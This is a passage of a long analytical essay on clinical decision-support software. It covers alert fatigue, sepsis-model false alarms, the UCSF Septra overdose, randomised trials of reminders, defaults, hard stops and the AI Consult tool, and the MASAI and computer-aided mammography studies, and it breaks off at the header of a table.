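One common explanation of alert fatigue is that clinicians receive more information than they have time to sort. Another is that they become used to an alert and stop noticing it. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues tested both explanations in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), using three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City.

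The records contained about 1.27 million reminders, such as prompts to give a vaccine, and 326,000 drug alerts. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit. If a clinician accepted 20% of reminders, for example, one more per visit would correspond to a rate of about 14%. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. About a quarter of reminders were repeats.

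Seeing more patients had no detectable effect. Ancker and colleagues also followed six newly introduced reminders to test for habituation. Acceptance peaked early and then declined for only one, a flu vaccine reminder, probably because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on.

The data therefore fit overload, particularly from uninformative alerts, better than gradual habituation. However, six reminders are a small sample, and the clinicians were receiving thousands of reminders a year, so they may have grown used to reminders in general before the new ones appeared. Ancker and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which the response rate to alerts about clinical trial recruitment fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

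The effect of repeats could also reflect good judgement. When clinicians had overridden a drug alert once, they overrode 99.9% of its repeats for the same patient. A doctor who has already considered and accepted the risk has little reason to reconsider it at every renewal. "Fatigue" may be the wrong word for this, because the doctor could be paying full attention. But she may dismiss the repeat just as quickly after the patient's condition has changed.

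### Why most sepsis alerts are false

Sepsis is rare enough to cause the same false-alarm problem as the dangerous drug orders in the earlier example. The Epic Sepsis Model, built into the electronic records sold by the US company Epic, scores patients every 15 minutes for their risk of sepsis. In recent data from the University of Michigan, 4.1% of patients developed sepsis. At one alert threshold, the second version of the model flagged 60% of patients with sepsis (its sensitivity) and correctly left 83% of the others unflagged (its specificity).

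Out of 1,000 patients, 41 would have sepsis and the model would flag about 25 of them. It would also flag 17% of the 959 patients without sepsis, or 163 people. Only 25 of the 188 flagged patients would have sepsis, which gives a positive predictive value of 13%. The table shows how this value changes with the model's accuracy and with how common sepsis is. The last row uses figures from MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland.

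| Setting | Patients with sepsis per 1,000 | Correct alerts | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 41 | 25 | 163 | 13% |
| Michigan, if sensitivity were 100% | 41 | 41 | 163 | 20% |
| Michigan, if specificity were 96% | 41 | 25 | 38 | 39% |
| MetroHealth (sensitivity 60%, specificity 96%) | 18 | 11 | 39 | 22% |

Even if the model found every case of sepsis, it would still raise four false alarms for each correct alert, because nearly all the false alarms come from the much larger group without sepsis. Raising the specificity helps more. The model is far more specific at MetroHealth, but the benefit is smaller than it would be at Michigan because sepsis is less than half as common at MetroHealth.

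The first version of the model became known for its poor results. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan. The model raised alerts for 18% of them but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and its positive predictive value was 12%. Only 183 of the 6,971 hospitalisations with alerts, about one in 38, involved a patient with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. The remaining alerts were false or concerned patients whom clinicians were already treating.

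Epic disputed the findings, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Part of the disagreement was over how to define sepsis and when it begins. A Michigan researcher quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* objected that the billing codes Epic had relied on were too imprecise.

Epic released the second version in 2022. Hospitals can adjust it using their own past data, and it addresses some earlier criticisms, including that the first version used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis. A doctor who has ordered antibiotics may already suspect an infection, so a prediction based on that order may add little to what they know. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 patient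 encounters at four US health systems.

They measured how often each version would give a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without. The new version did so 82% to 92% of the time, depending on the health system, and the old one did so 65% to 84% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%. With both set to detect 60% of sepsis cases, the new version's positive predictive value was 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one.

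This is an improvement, but most alerts are still false. A hospital would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for every patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours. Reported accuracy has generally been better for rival models, including COMPOSER and Sepsis Watch, but Wong and colleagues say that all sepsis prediction models have the problem of false alerts. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version and that more than 100 still had the old one.

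Alerts may also have made the new version look more accurate than it was. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered antibiotics and a laboratory culture, and an alert could have prompted them to order both. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided this by running the new version on 198,494 encounters without showing its scores to clinicians. At a threshold that detected 82% of cases, the model's positive predictive value was 11.4%. Its ability to distinguish patients with sepsis fell from 89% to 75% when the researchers used only scores from before a doctor had ordered a lactate test, often an early sign that someone suspects sepsis.

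### The overdose at UCSF

Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), describes in his book *The Digital Doctor* (2015) how a hospital with several layers of electronic checks gave a patient almost 39 times the right dose of an antibiotic. The patient, a 16-year-old boy with a rare genetic disease, came to UCSF's children's hospital for a colonoscopy in July 2013. At home, he took one double-strength tablet of the antibiotic, Septra, twice a day. Each tablet contained 160 mg of trimethoprim, one of the drug's two active ingredients.

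The boy weighed 38.6 kg, and hospital policy required doctors to set doses by weight for children under 40 kg. His doctor ordered 5 mg per kilogram, which came to 193 mg. Hospital rules did not allow the pharmacist to round a dose that far from the 160 mg in a tablet, so he asked the doctor to re-enter the order as 160 mg.

She typed 160, but the order form was still set to milligrams per kilogram. The software multiplied 160 by the patient's weight, 38.6 kg, and produced an order for 6,176 mg, or about 38½ tablets.

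The doctor and the pharmacist each dismissed an overdose alert. Wachter reports that the hospital's pharmacists got alerts on nearly half of about 350,000 medication orders a month, and that a warning about an enormous overdose looked much like one about a slightly high dose.

A robot then packaged the tablets. The nurse, who was working away from her usual unit, thought the number was strange. But a doctor and a pharmacist had approved the order, and when she scanned the tablets, the barcode system confirmed that they matched it. The boy took all of them. Hours later he had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he recovered.

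The doctor and pharmacist disregarded software that was right. The nurse was reassured when the scanner confirmed that the tablets matched the order, but the scanner could not have detected the mistake because it did not check whether the order was safe. Each approval also made the next person less likely to object, since the nurse could reasonably assume that two better-qualified people had considered the dose.

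### Overriding alerts while relying on the system

The earlier example of drug orders also showed that a person can dismiss alerts and still depend on them. Override rates measure what human-factors researchers call *compliance*, which is acting when an alarm sounds, but not *reliance*, which is assuming that all is well when it doesn't.

In the study by Isaac and colleagues, 6.6% of attempted prescriptions triggered an alert. At that rate, a doctor who writes 1,000 prescriptions would see 66 alerts. If she overrides 60 of them, her override rate is 91%, and she appears to judge independently of the software. But the other 934 prescriptions triggered no alert, and the log doesn't record how carefully she checked them. If five of those were dangerous and she didn't notice because no alert appeared, her override rate would still be 91%.

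The students in Lyell and colleagues' experiment relied on the absence of alerts in this way. Experienced prescribers may do so even more, because software that warns about so much seems unlikely to miss anything serious.

A missing alert can mean that the drug is safe, but it can also mean that the hospital has turned the alert off, the patient's medicine list is incomplete, or the software lacks the data it needs. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria within an hour of arrival, before they had a blood count, and the second version of the Epic model can't produce a reliable score that early without one. A clinician who took the lack of an alert to mean that these patients didn't have sepsis would be wrong.

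The timing of advice may also help explain why clinicians dismiss drug interaction alerts but followed wrong diagnoses in experiments. An alert usually arrives after the doctor has chosen a treatment, so accepting it means finding another one. Advice that a doctor has asked for arrives before the doctor has decided, so accepting it saves work. In the experiments, the advice answered the question the clinicians were working on.

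However, interruption can't be the whole explanation. AI Consult's red alerts also interrupted clinicians at Penda's clinics, and the clinicians usually followed them at least partly. Those alerts were based on the clinician's own notes about the patient, whereas many drug alerts contain only a general warning about a pair of medicines.

Warnings can be irrelevant even when doctors ask for them. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* describes a system that shows many of its warnings only when a doctor presses a button to check a prescription. This spares doctors interruptions, but many of the warnings were still irrelevant to the patient. A doctor who sees no problem may also never press the button.

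### How hospitals respond

Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after it removed irrelevant alerts. However, *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2008) found limited opportunities to turn off frequently overridden alerts safely. The researchers asked doctors and pharmacists about 24 of these alerts and questioned whether several of the reasons given for removing them were safe. For example, an alert that is useless to a heart specialist may still help a surgeon who rarely prescribes the drug.

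Hospitals can also rank alerts so that the most serious stand out, but this doesn't always reduce overriding. When van der Sijs added a seriousness level to the text of alerts, doctors were better informed but overrode more alerts.

Ranking alerts has more effect when the rank changes what the prescriber is allowed to do. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital with three levels of alert. The system stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions that triggered a mandatory alert, 54.2% of those that triggered a warning and 1% of those that triggered a reminder. The mandatory alerts probably concerned clearer mistakes, so the level may not explain the whole difference. But some types of inappropriate prescription were more likely to go through because the hospital had downgraded their alerts to reminders. Whoever sets the levels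 therefore has considerable influence over what patients receive, and the prescriber has little say at the top level, which resembles a hard stop.

A third approach is to let software decide which alerts a clinician sees. A simple version hides repeats for a fixed period. Wong and colleagues calculated that suppressing further sepsis alerts for eight hours after the first would greatly reduce their number, but most of the remaining alerts would still be false. More selective software could use the patient's record, for example to hide an allergy warning for a drug the patient has since tolerated.

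Good filters would help clinicians notice the alerts that matter, but they would also move part of the decision to the software. A doctor who overrides an alert has at least had a chance to consider the risk. Hiding the alert removes that chance and leaves the software to determine whether the risk deserves her attention, which is a form of pre-emption. Commercial interests can also influence which alerts appear, as they did in the Practice Fusion case discussed later.

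A filter would also make the hospital's figures look better even if it was unsafe. Suppose a system produces 1,000 alerts a month and doctors override 900, of which 880 are trivial and 20 are important. If a filter hides 800 of the trivial alerts and 10 of the important ones, and doctors respond to the rest as before, overrides fall from 900 to 90 and the override rate from 90% to 47%. But doctors no longer have a chance to reconsider the 10 important alerts it hid. To find such alerts, the hospital would have to log what the filter hides and ask a pharmacist to check a sample against the patients' records.

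## Randomised trials of advice, defaults and hard stops in working clinics

Alert logs record how clinicians respond to a warning, but not what they would have done without it. Randomised trials can estimate this by comparing patients, clinicians or hospitals randomly assigned to get the tool with those that were not. They can also test whether the tool improves patients' outcomes, which few studies of alerts have tried to measure.

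Researchers have run randomised trials of tools that leave clinicians very different amounts of discretion, from reminders a doctor can ignore to alerts that block an order. If discretion limits a tool's influence, practice should change more when clinicians have less of it.

### Reviews of decision-support trials

*Effects of Computer-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems on Physician Performance* (Hunt, Haynes and colleagues, 1998) reviewed 68 controlled trials. In *The Promises and Perils of Modelling Medical Reasoning*, Wyatt (1999) points out that software advising on treatment or prevention clearly improved practice in 33 of 45 trials (73%), but diagnostic software did so in only one of five. Wyatt argues that doctors seldom need help with diagnosis. When one group of physicians got online access to the medical literature, 6% of their searches concerned diagnosis and 41% the choice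 of treatment. A program could therefore outperform doctors at diagnosis in a test and still make little difference in a clinic.

Five trials are too few to settle the matter. *Effects of Computerized Clinical Decision Support Systems on Practitioner Performance* (Garg, Adhikari and colleagues, 2005) reviewed 100 trials, 88 of them randomised. Diagnostic software improved practice in 4 of 10 trials and other software in 58 of 87, so the gap was smaller but remained. One of the unsuccessful diagnostic trials tested a program for acute abdominal pain, the complaint on which the Leeds program had done so well. Reminders about vaccinations, screening and other preventive care had the best record, improving practice in 16 of 21 trials. Doctors probably agree with most of these reminders and had simply forgotten to provide the care.

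Garg and colleagues counted a trial as a success if at least half of the outcomes it measured improved significantly. By this standard, software improved practice in 62 of 97 trials but improved patients' outcomes in only 7 of 52, and no trial found a reduction in deaths. Software that prompted clinicians automatically succeeded in 73% of trials, compared with 47% for software they had to start themselves. Trials run by the software's developers succeeded 74% of the time, compared with 28% for those run by other researchers. Developers may be better at installing their own product, or more inclined to report good results.

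Kwan, Lo and colleagues (2020) pooled 122 trials in *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* and found that decision support raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 7.6). Results varied widely, and in the top quarter of trials the gain was between 10 and 62 points. In the 30 trials that reported clinical outcomes, the share of patients who reached a target such as controlled blood pressure rose by a median of only 0.3 points. Sarkar and Samal (2020) pointed out the lack of a significant clinical gain in an accompanying editorial.

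Real benefits would be hard to detect at this scale. Suppose a drug cuts the risk of a heart attack from 10% to 8%, and software raises the share of eligible patients who get it from 50% to 56%. The heart attack rate among eligible patients would fall from 9% to 8.88%, or one fewer for every 830 patients. A trial would need almost 900,000 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

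Sometimes, though, better advice doesn't help because something other than bad decisions is causing the problem. Wyatt describes a program for managing chest pain in an emergency room where patients were waiting too long for treatment. The main cause was a shortage of beds on the cardiac unit, so the program hardly helped.

Garg and colleagues included only systems whose advice a practitioner reviewed before anyone acted on it, so their review provides no evidence about software that acts alone.

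### Advice that clinicians can ignore

Moja, Polo Friz and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of a Hospital-Based Computerized Decision Support System on Clinician Recommendations*, tested ordinary reminders on the internal medicine wards of an Italian hospital. They randomly assigned 6,480 patients to two groups. The software checked every patient's record for problems, but doctors saw its reminders for only one group. Doctors resolved 38.0% of the problems in that group and 33.7% in the other. Deaths and length of stay did not differ significantly.

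Doctors dealt with 38% of the flagged problems, but they would have dealt with most of these anyway. A hospital without a comparison group might have credited the software with all of them. The trial may slightly understate the software's effect, because the same doctors treated both groups and could have applied what they learned from the reminders to patients in the comparison group.

Requiring a response to an alert does not necessarily make it more effective. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) studied warnings about giving the blood thinner warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers, a combination that can cause bleeding. Half the clinicians got a standard commercial alert, and the others got a new version that they had to answer before continuing. Clinicians dropped the order after 28%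 of the standard alerts and 25% of the new ones.

*Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems* (2013), an analysis of 162 randomised trials, suggests the opposite. Systems that made clinicians give a reason for overriding advice had about 11 times the odds of success of systems that did not. But the confidence interval ran from 2 to 64, and the two groups of systems may have differed in many other ways. Strom and colleagues compared two versions of the same warning in the same hospitals, so their study gives better evidence about the effect of demanding a response, at least for that warning.

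### Two trials of AI Consult

AI Consult, Penda's language-model tool, also leaves the decision to the clinician. In the first study, by Korom and colleagues, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic, 57 in all, and the other 49 worked without it. Independent physicians judged a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The reductions in error described earlier amount to one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14.

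These gains also depended on managers' efforts to get clinicians to act on the alerts. Penda ran the model silently for clinicians without access, to measure how often they would have finished a visit with a red alert unresolved. In the first month, clinicians who could see the alerts left them unresolved almost as often as those who couldn't. Penda's managers thought the alerts were generally good, so they appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to promote the tool, coached clinicians individually and told each one how their rate of unresolved red alerts ranked against their peers'. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool, while it stayed at 40% among those without it. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% in the first month to 13% afterwards.

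The clinicians kept the same formal authority throughout, but disagreeing with the software now lowered their ranking. Korom and colleagues recognise that a clinician may deliberately leave an alert unresolved, but the ranking did not distinguish those alerts from ignored ones. In their ratings, the physicians found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits with an unresolved red alert about the diagnosis, compared with 21% of visits that ended with a green tick. The alerts were therefore informative, but the physicians found no diagnostic error in more than half of the visits with an unresolved one, which suggests that some disagreement was reasonable. A clinician who wanted a better ranking would have had a reason to give way in those cases too.

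The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error. OpenAI, which makes the model, funded the study and took part in the analysis. Patients' own reports were inconclusive. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, but Penda had answers from fewer than 40% of patients.

Agweyu and colleagues then ran a trial, funded by the Gates Foundation, to measure patients' outcomes. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed their patients for 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. It occurred in 2.2% of the 4,693 patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the 4,654 whose clinicians did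 not.

After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool, although the raw failure rate was slightly higher. The adjustment mattered because the researchers randomised clinicians, and the two groups' patients came from different mixes of clinics. One clinic contributed 585 patients to the comparison group and 90 to the AI Consult group, while another contributed 401 and 1,088. Adjusting for this is reasonable, but a result that changes direction after adjustment is weak evidence of benefit. The confidence interval was also wide, from 45% lower odds to 8% higher.

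Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures. They estimate that the effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. Clinicians with the tool recorded more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans, but prescribed antibiotics correctly for fever about as often as clinicians without it. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents it cost to run the model.

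A 14-day follow-up could easily have missed some benefits. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, the clinical officer, credits AI Consult with prompting her to catch a whooshing sound in an infant's heart. Otherwise, she says, "that child would have just gone home." A specialist confirmed a heart defect. Such cases are rare, and a missed defect might cause no obvious trouble for months. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions.

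This trial also tested the tool without Penda's earlier campaign, since the researchers added no incentives to follow the tool's advice. So it can't show what would happen to patients if managers pressed clinicians to resolve every red alert.

### Ventilator instructions at LDS Hospital

Clinicians sometimes follow almost all the advice they are given, even when they are free to refuse it. At LDS Hospital in Salt Lake City, Alan Morris, Thomas East and colleagues developed computerised protocols for patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome, a form of lung failure that often requires a mechanical ventilator. The software used the patient's blood oxygen and current ventilator settings to produce a specific instruction, such as to lower the oxygen concentration by a certain amount, which the bedside clinician could carry out or decline.

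Morris's team first used the protocols to keep care consistent in a trial of another treatment. Both groups in that trial followed the protocols, so it could not show whether they helped. East and colleagues tested the protocols in a trial published in 1999. They randomly assigned 200 patients at ten US hospitals to ventilation with or without the computer's instructions. The software issued 38,546 instructions, and clinicians followed 94% of them.

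Garg and colleagues report that patients in the protocol group had less lung injury from the ventilator and less organ failure. Survival and time in intensive care did not improve. At one of the hospitals, patients in the protocol group received smaller breaths and spent less time at high pressures, which may explain how the protocols reduced injury.

These instructions were more specific than a typical drug alert, and they arrived when the clinician had to choose the next setting anyway. Each was also a small change that staff could reverse after the next blood test. Clinicians refused 6% of the instructions, about 2,300 in all, so they were not following the software automatically in every case. But the overall rate can't show whether they refused the right ones, and if they didn't, the software was in practice controlling the ventilator.

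### Changing the default

Defaults go further than advice. *Default palliative care consultation for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (Courtright and colleagues, 2024) tested one at 11 US hospitals. Doctors normally have to request a consultation with a palliative care team, which helps seriously ill patients with symptoms and treatment decisions. In the trial, the electronic record ordered the consultation automatically for patients aged 65 or over with advanced lung disease, dementia or kidney failure, and clinicians could opt out.

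The researchers used a stepped-wedge design, in which every hospital starts with usual care and switches to the default at a randomly chosen time. More of the usual-care data come from early in the trial, so the analysis has to separate the effect of the default from other changes over time.

When consultations were ordered automatically, the share of patients who had one rose from 16.6% to 43.9%, and consultations took place 1.2 days sooner, according to the University of Pennsylvania. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, reports that clinicians cancelled fewer than 10% of the automatic orders. Clinicians could already request a consultation before the change, so the increase shows how much the old arrangement had depended on someone taking the initiative.

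Clinicians cancelled few of the orders, perhaps because they agreed that these patients needed palliative care, or perhaps because cancelling took effort. Leaving the order unexamined was fairly safe because a consultation rarely does harm. It would be riskier to do the same with an order for an unneeded drug.

Far fewer patients had a consultation than the cancellation rate alone suggests. Part of the reason may be that the trial did not require hospitals to hire more palliative care staff, and an automatic order doesn't give existing staff more time for consultations. The default also did not shorten hospital stays, the trial's main outcome. Length of stay matters to hospitals, but it is a poor measure of whether patients had less pain or got the treatment they wanted.

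In *Algorithm-based palliative care in patients with cancer*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues used an algorithm to select patients for automatic referral, and required clinicians who opted out to give a reason. A clinician who did nothing therefore accepted both the software's choice of patient and its choice of action.

### The hard stop that ended early

Brian Strom's team at the University of Pennsylvania also tested an alert that blocked orders combining warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the antibiotic in the UCSF overdose. The combination can cause dangerous bleeding, but some patients urgently need both drugs. HealthExec's *CPOE hard-stop alerts have limitations* describes the alert as "nearly" a hard stop, because clinicians could still get past it in some circumstances.

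The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to the new hard-stop alert or to standard practice, starting in August 2006. They counted a response as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Responses were successful after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the hard-stop group and 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the comparison group. A response still counted as successful if the clinician placed the same order an hour later, so these figures may overstate how many patients avoided the combination.

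The university's research ethics board ended the trial after six months. Four patients in the hard-stop group had waited too long for a drug they needed, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. Penn Medicine reports that none of them came to harm.

If clinicians in the hard-stop group had responded at the comparison group's rate, they would have dropped about 26 orders instead of 111. The hard stop therefore led to about 85 more dropped orders and four known delays, or one delay for every 21 extra dropped orders. The trial was too small to show how often the combination would have caused serious bleeding or how dangerous the delays were, so it can't establish whether the benefit outweighed the harm. The board's decision was still understandable, because the hospital had created the delays itself and could stop them at once.

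An alert that doctors could override would probably have prevented the delays, since a doctor who knew that the patient needed both drugs could have continued immediately. But it would also have let through many orders that the hard stop prevented. Software that could identify patients who needed both drugs would avoid this conflict, though a hospital with such software would have less need for a hard stop.

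### MASAI and the second reader

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial used AI software to determine whether one or two would read each examination. The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Those scoring 10 went to two radiologists and the rest went to one. Radiologists could see the score and, for examinations scoring 8 or higher, marks on suspicious areas.

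The software set the number of readers for each woman without a clinician's approval, so this part of the process was autonomous. But a radiologist still read every mammogram and decided whether to recall the woman for further tests.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of the trial, which individually randomised 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, meaning those diagnosed after a negative screening result and before the next scheduled screening or within two years. These include cancers the radiologists missed, so a rise could indicate that removing the second reader was unsafe.

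There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. The confidence interval ran from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so the result met that standard but did not prove that AI reduced interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading workload.

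AI-supported screening detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for double reading, with no increase in false positives. These percentages imply that AI-supported screening found about 338 cancers and 82 appeared later (interval cancers), while double reading found about 262 and 93 appeared later. Most of the gain in sensitivity came from finding more cancers at screening, since sensitivity with AI would still have been 78% if both groups had had 93 interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers may have been slow-growing ones that would never have caused harm. Two years of follow-up can't show how many, or whether earlier detection will save lives.

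Because the software did several things at once, the trial can't show which of them helped. Radiologists may have found more cancers because of the marks but missed others without a second reader, and a low score could have made some of them less careful. But MASAI tested the combination that a screening programme would use, and it measured an outcome that matters to patients.

Gommers stresses in The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* that AI-supported screening still needs at least one radiologist. MASAI does not show that removing the remaining reader for low-risk examinations would be safe, because at least one radiologist read every woman's mammograms in the trial.

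### Does less discretion mean a larger effect?

The trials with comparable measures broadly support the claim that tools change practice more when they leave clinicians less discretion. In each pair of percentages in the table, the first is for clinicians or patients without the tool and the second is for those with it. In the second row, the first figure is for the standard alert instead.

| Tool | How a clinician could disagree | Change in practice | Result for patients |
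|---|---|---|---|
| Ward reminders | Ignore them | Problems resolved: 34% to 38% | Deaths and length of stay similar |
| Painkiller alert that required a response | Answer and continue | Orders dropped: 28% to 25% | Not the trial's subject |
| AI Consult with coaching | Acknowledge and continue | Visits with an unresolved red alert: 40% to 20% | No significant difference in recovery |
| Default palliative care order | Cancel the order | Patients who had a consultation: 17% to 44% | Length of stay similar |
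| Nearly hard stop | Obtain an exception | Orders dropped: 14% to 57% | Four delayed treatments |

The tools concerned different decisions, however, and hospitals are more likely to use a hard stop for orders they consider clearly dangerous. Prescribers might have given up more of those orders even after an ordinary warning. The two warfarin trials offer the best comparison, because the same team ran both in the same health system at around the same time. Requiring an answer made no difference, while blocking the order had a large effect. But even these trials involved different drugs, and clinicians may find it easier to replace an antibiotic than to leave a patient in pain.

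The ventilator protocols are an exception to the pattern, since clinicians could refuse any instruction but still followed 94% of them. AI Consult is a partial exception, because its influence grew when managers started ranking clinicians, even though they were as free to reject the software's advice as before. A tool's influence therefore depends on how useful its advice is and what happens to clinicians who reject it, as well as on whether they are formally allowed to do so.

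Tools that changed practice more did not reliably benefit patients more. The hard stop changed the most orders and was the only one of these tools whose trial ended because of delays in treatment. When clinicians have less discretion, they can do less to correct the tool, so it matters more whether the tool is right about each patient and what happens when it is wrong. A wrong score in MASAI could mean that a woman's mammogram did not get a second reading, but a radiologist still examined it. A patient whose antibiotic was wrongly blocked went without treatment until somebody obtained the drug.

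### After the trial ends

Most of these trials were too short to detect a gradual change in how clinicians work. The main period of Penda's first study lasted seven weeks, the study that followed enrolled patients for 12 weeks, and the hard-stop trial ran for six months. MASAI followed women for two years but covered only one round of screening. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, has called for research on later rounds.

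Moja and colleagues found no more alert fatigue late in their trial than early on. This is useful evidence about reminders on one hospital's wards, but it doesn't show whether doctors checked other parts of the record less carefully because they expected the software to remind them.

A trial can also fail to reveal a loss of skill that has already happened, because clinicians may score well with a tool that compensates for what they have forgotten. Agweyu and colleagues warn that sustained reliance on automated reasoning could erode clinicians' skills, but their trial compared clinicians who had the tool with those who didn't. To detect deskilling, researchers would have to take the tool away from clinicians who had been using it and then test them.

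A tool's effect becomes harder to measure once a successful trial leads a hospital to give everyone the tool, because the comparison group disappears. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have started to use AI in breast screening, and Lång says a region needs to do little more than connect the software to its existing systems. A programme could later allow less time for each reading, or a vendor could update the software, without anyone repeating the trial.

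A clinic could keep measuring by using Penda's silent mode to hide the tool's advice in a small, randomly chosen share of visits, with a second clinician ready to catch serious errors. If clinicians made more mistakes in those visits each year, with similar patients, that would be evidence that their unaided skill was declining. Comparing those visits with the rest would also show whether the tool still helped. But some patients would go without advice that might have helped them, which becomes harder to justify as the tool improves.

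## Screening programmes before and after computer aid

Most randomised trials end before clinicians have worked with a tool for long. Observational studies can follow a service for years and compare its results before and after it adopts the tool, or with the results of services that don't have it. The best-known examples concern software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms and software that marks growths during colonoscopies. The mammography studies test whether a widely used tool improved decisions, and the colonoscopy studies test whether doctors who get used to a tool do worse without it.

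A before-and-after comparison can show that results changed when a clinic introduced a tool, but not that the tool caused the change. Suppose a clinic recalls 10% of women for further tests before it installs software and 13% afterwards. The software may be responsible, but the clinic may also have hired less experienced radiologists or started to see younger women, whose mammograms are harder to read. If the recall rate at similar clinics without the software rose from 10% to 12% over the same period, the software probably accounts for only one of the three percentage points. This estimate assumes that, without the software, the clinic's recall rate would have risen by as much as theirs did.

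### How marking software became standard in mammography

Computer-aided detection software analyses a digitised mammogram and marks areas that might be cancer, such as dense patches or clusters of tiny calcium deposits. The radiologist should read the whole mammogram first, then look at the marks and decide whether any need attention. The FDA approved the software in 1998, after promising studies in which radiologists read test sets of mammograms.

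In 2001, US radiologists used the software for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, increased its payment for the software in 2002. By 2008, radiologists used it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* describes the same sequence of approval, payment and rapid adoption.

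The timing suggests that payment was an important cause, though probably not the only one, because clinics were also replacing film with digital images, which made the software easier to use. Payment for each use gave clinics a reason to run the software whether or not it helped anyone read a mammogram.

### What happened in ordinary clinics

The first large study of the software in everyday practice appeared nine years after approval. Joshua Fenton and colleagues (2007) examined 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities in three US states. Seven of the facilities started using the software between 1998 and 2002. Their radiologists then recalled 13.2% of women, up from 10.1%, and the biopsy rate rose by about 20%. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists cleared, fell from 90.2% to 87.2%.

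The radiologists found 4.15 cancers per 1,000 mammograms before the software was introduced and 4.20 afterwards. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but the seven facilities had only 156 patients with cancer in the later period, so the increase could have been due to chance. NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007) reports an estimate that for each additional woman whose cancer the software helped to find, 156 women had a false recall and 14 had an unnecessary biopsy.

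*NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism* (Ridley, 2007) reports objections from supporters of the software. They argued that radiologists at the facilities with the software had less experience and saw women at lower risk. This matters for comparisons between facilities, but patients and radiologists at the seven facilities were similar before and after the change. Supporters also argued that the radiologists were still learning to use the software. Fenton replied that the facilities had used it for 18 months on average, that leaving out the first three months made little difference, and that the effects showed no sign of fading.

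In a more favourable 2008 study, the software improved sensitivity with only a small increase in recalls (Yee, *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*). Fenton and colleagues then extended their own study to 1.6 million mammograms at 90 facilities, 25 of which used the software. In these results, published in 2011, the recall rate at the facilities that adopted it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, and sensitivity did not change (NEJM Clinician). A positive result also became less likely to mean cancer (Yee, 2011, *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows*).

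The harm was much smaller than in the first study, with about 5 extra recalls per 1,000 women instead of 31. Radiologists may have learned to dismiss more of the marks, or the seven facilities in the first study may have been unusual. The larger study still found no improvement in sensitivity to offset the extra recalls.

Lehman and colleagues (2015) compared digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, including 495,818 that radiologists read with the software and 129,807 that they read without it. Specificity was almost identical, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software did not change the results.

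| Study | Recalls, without and with the software | Specificity | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
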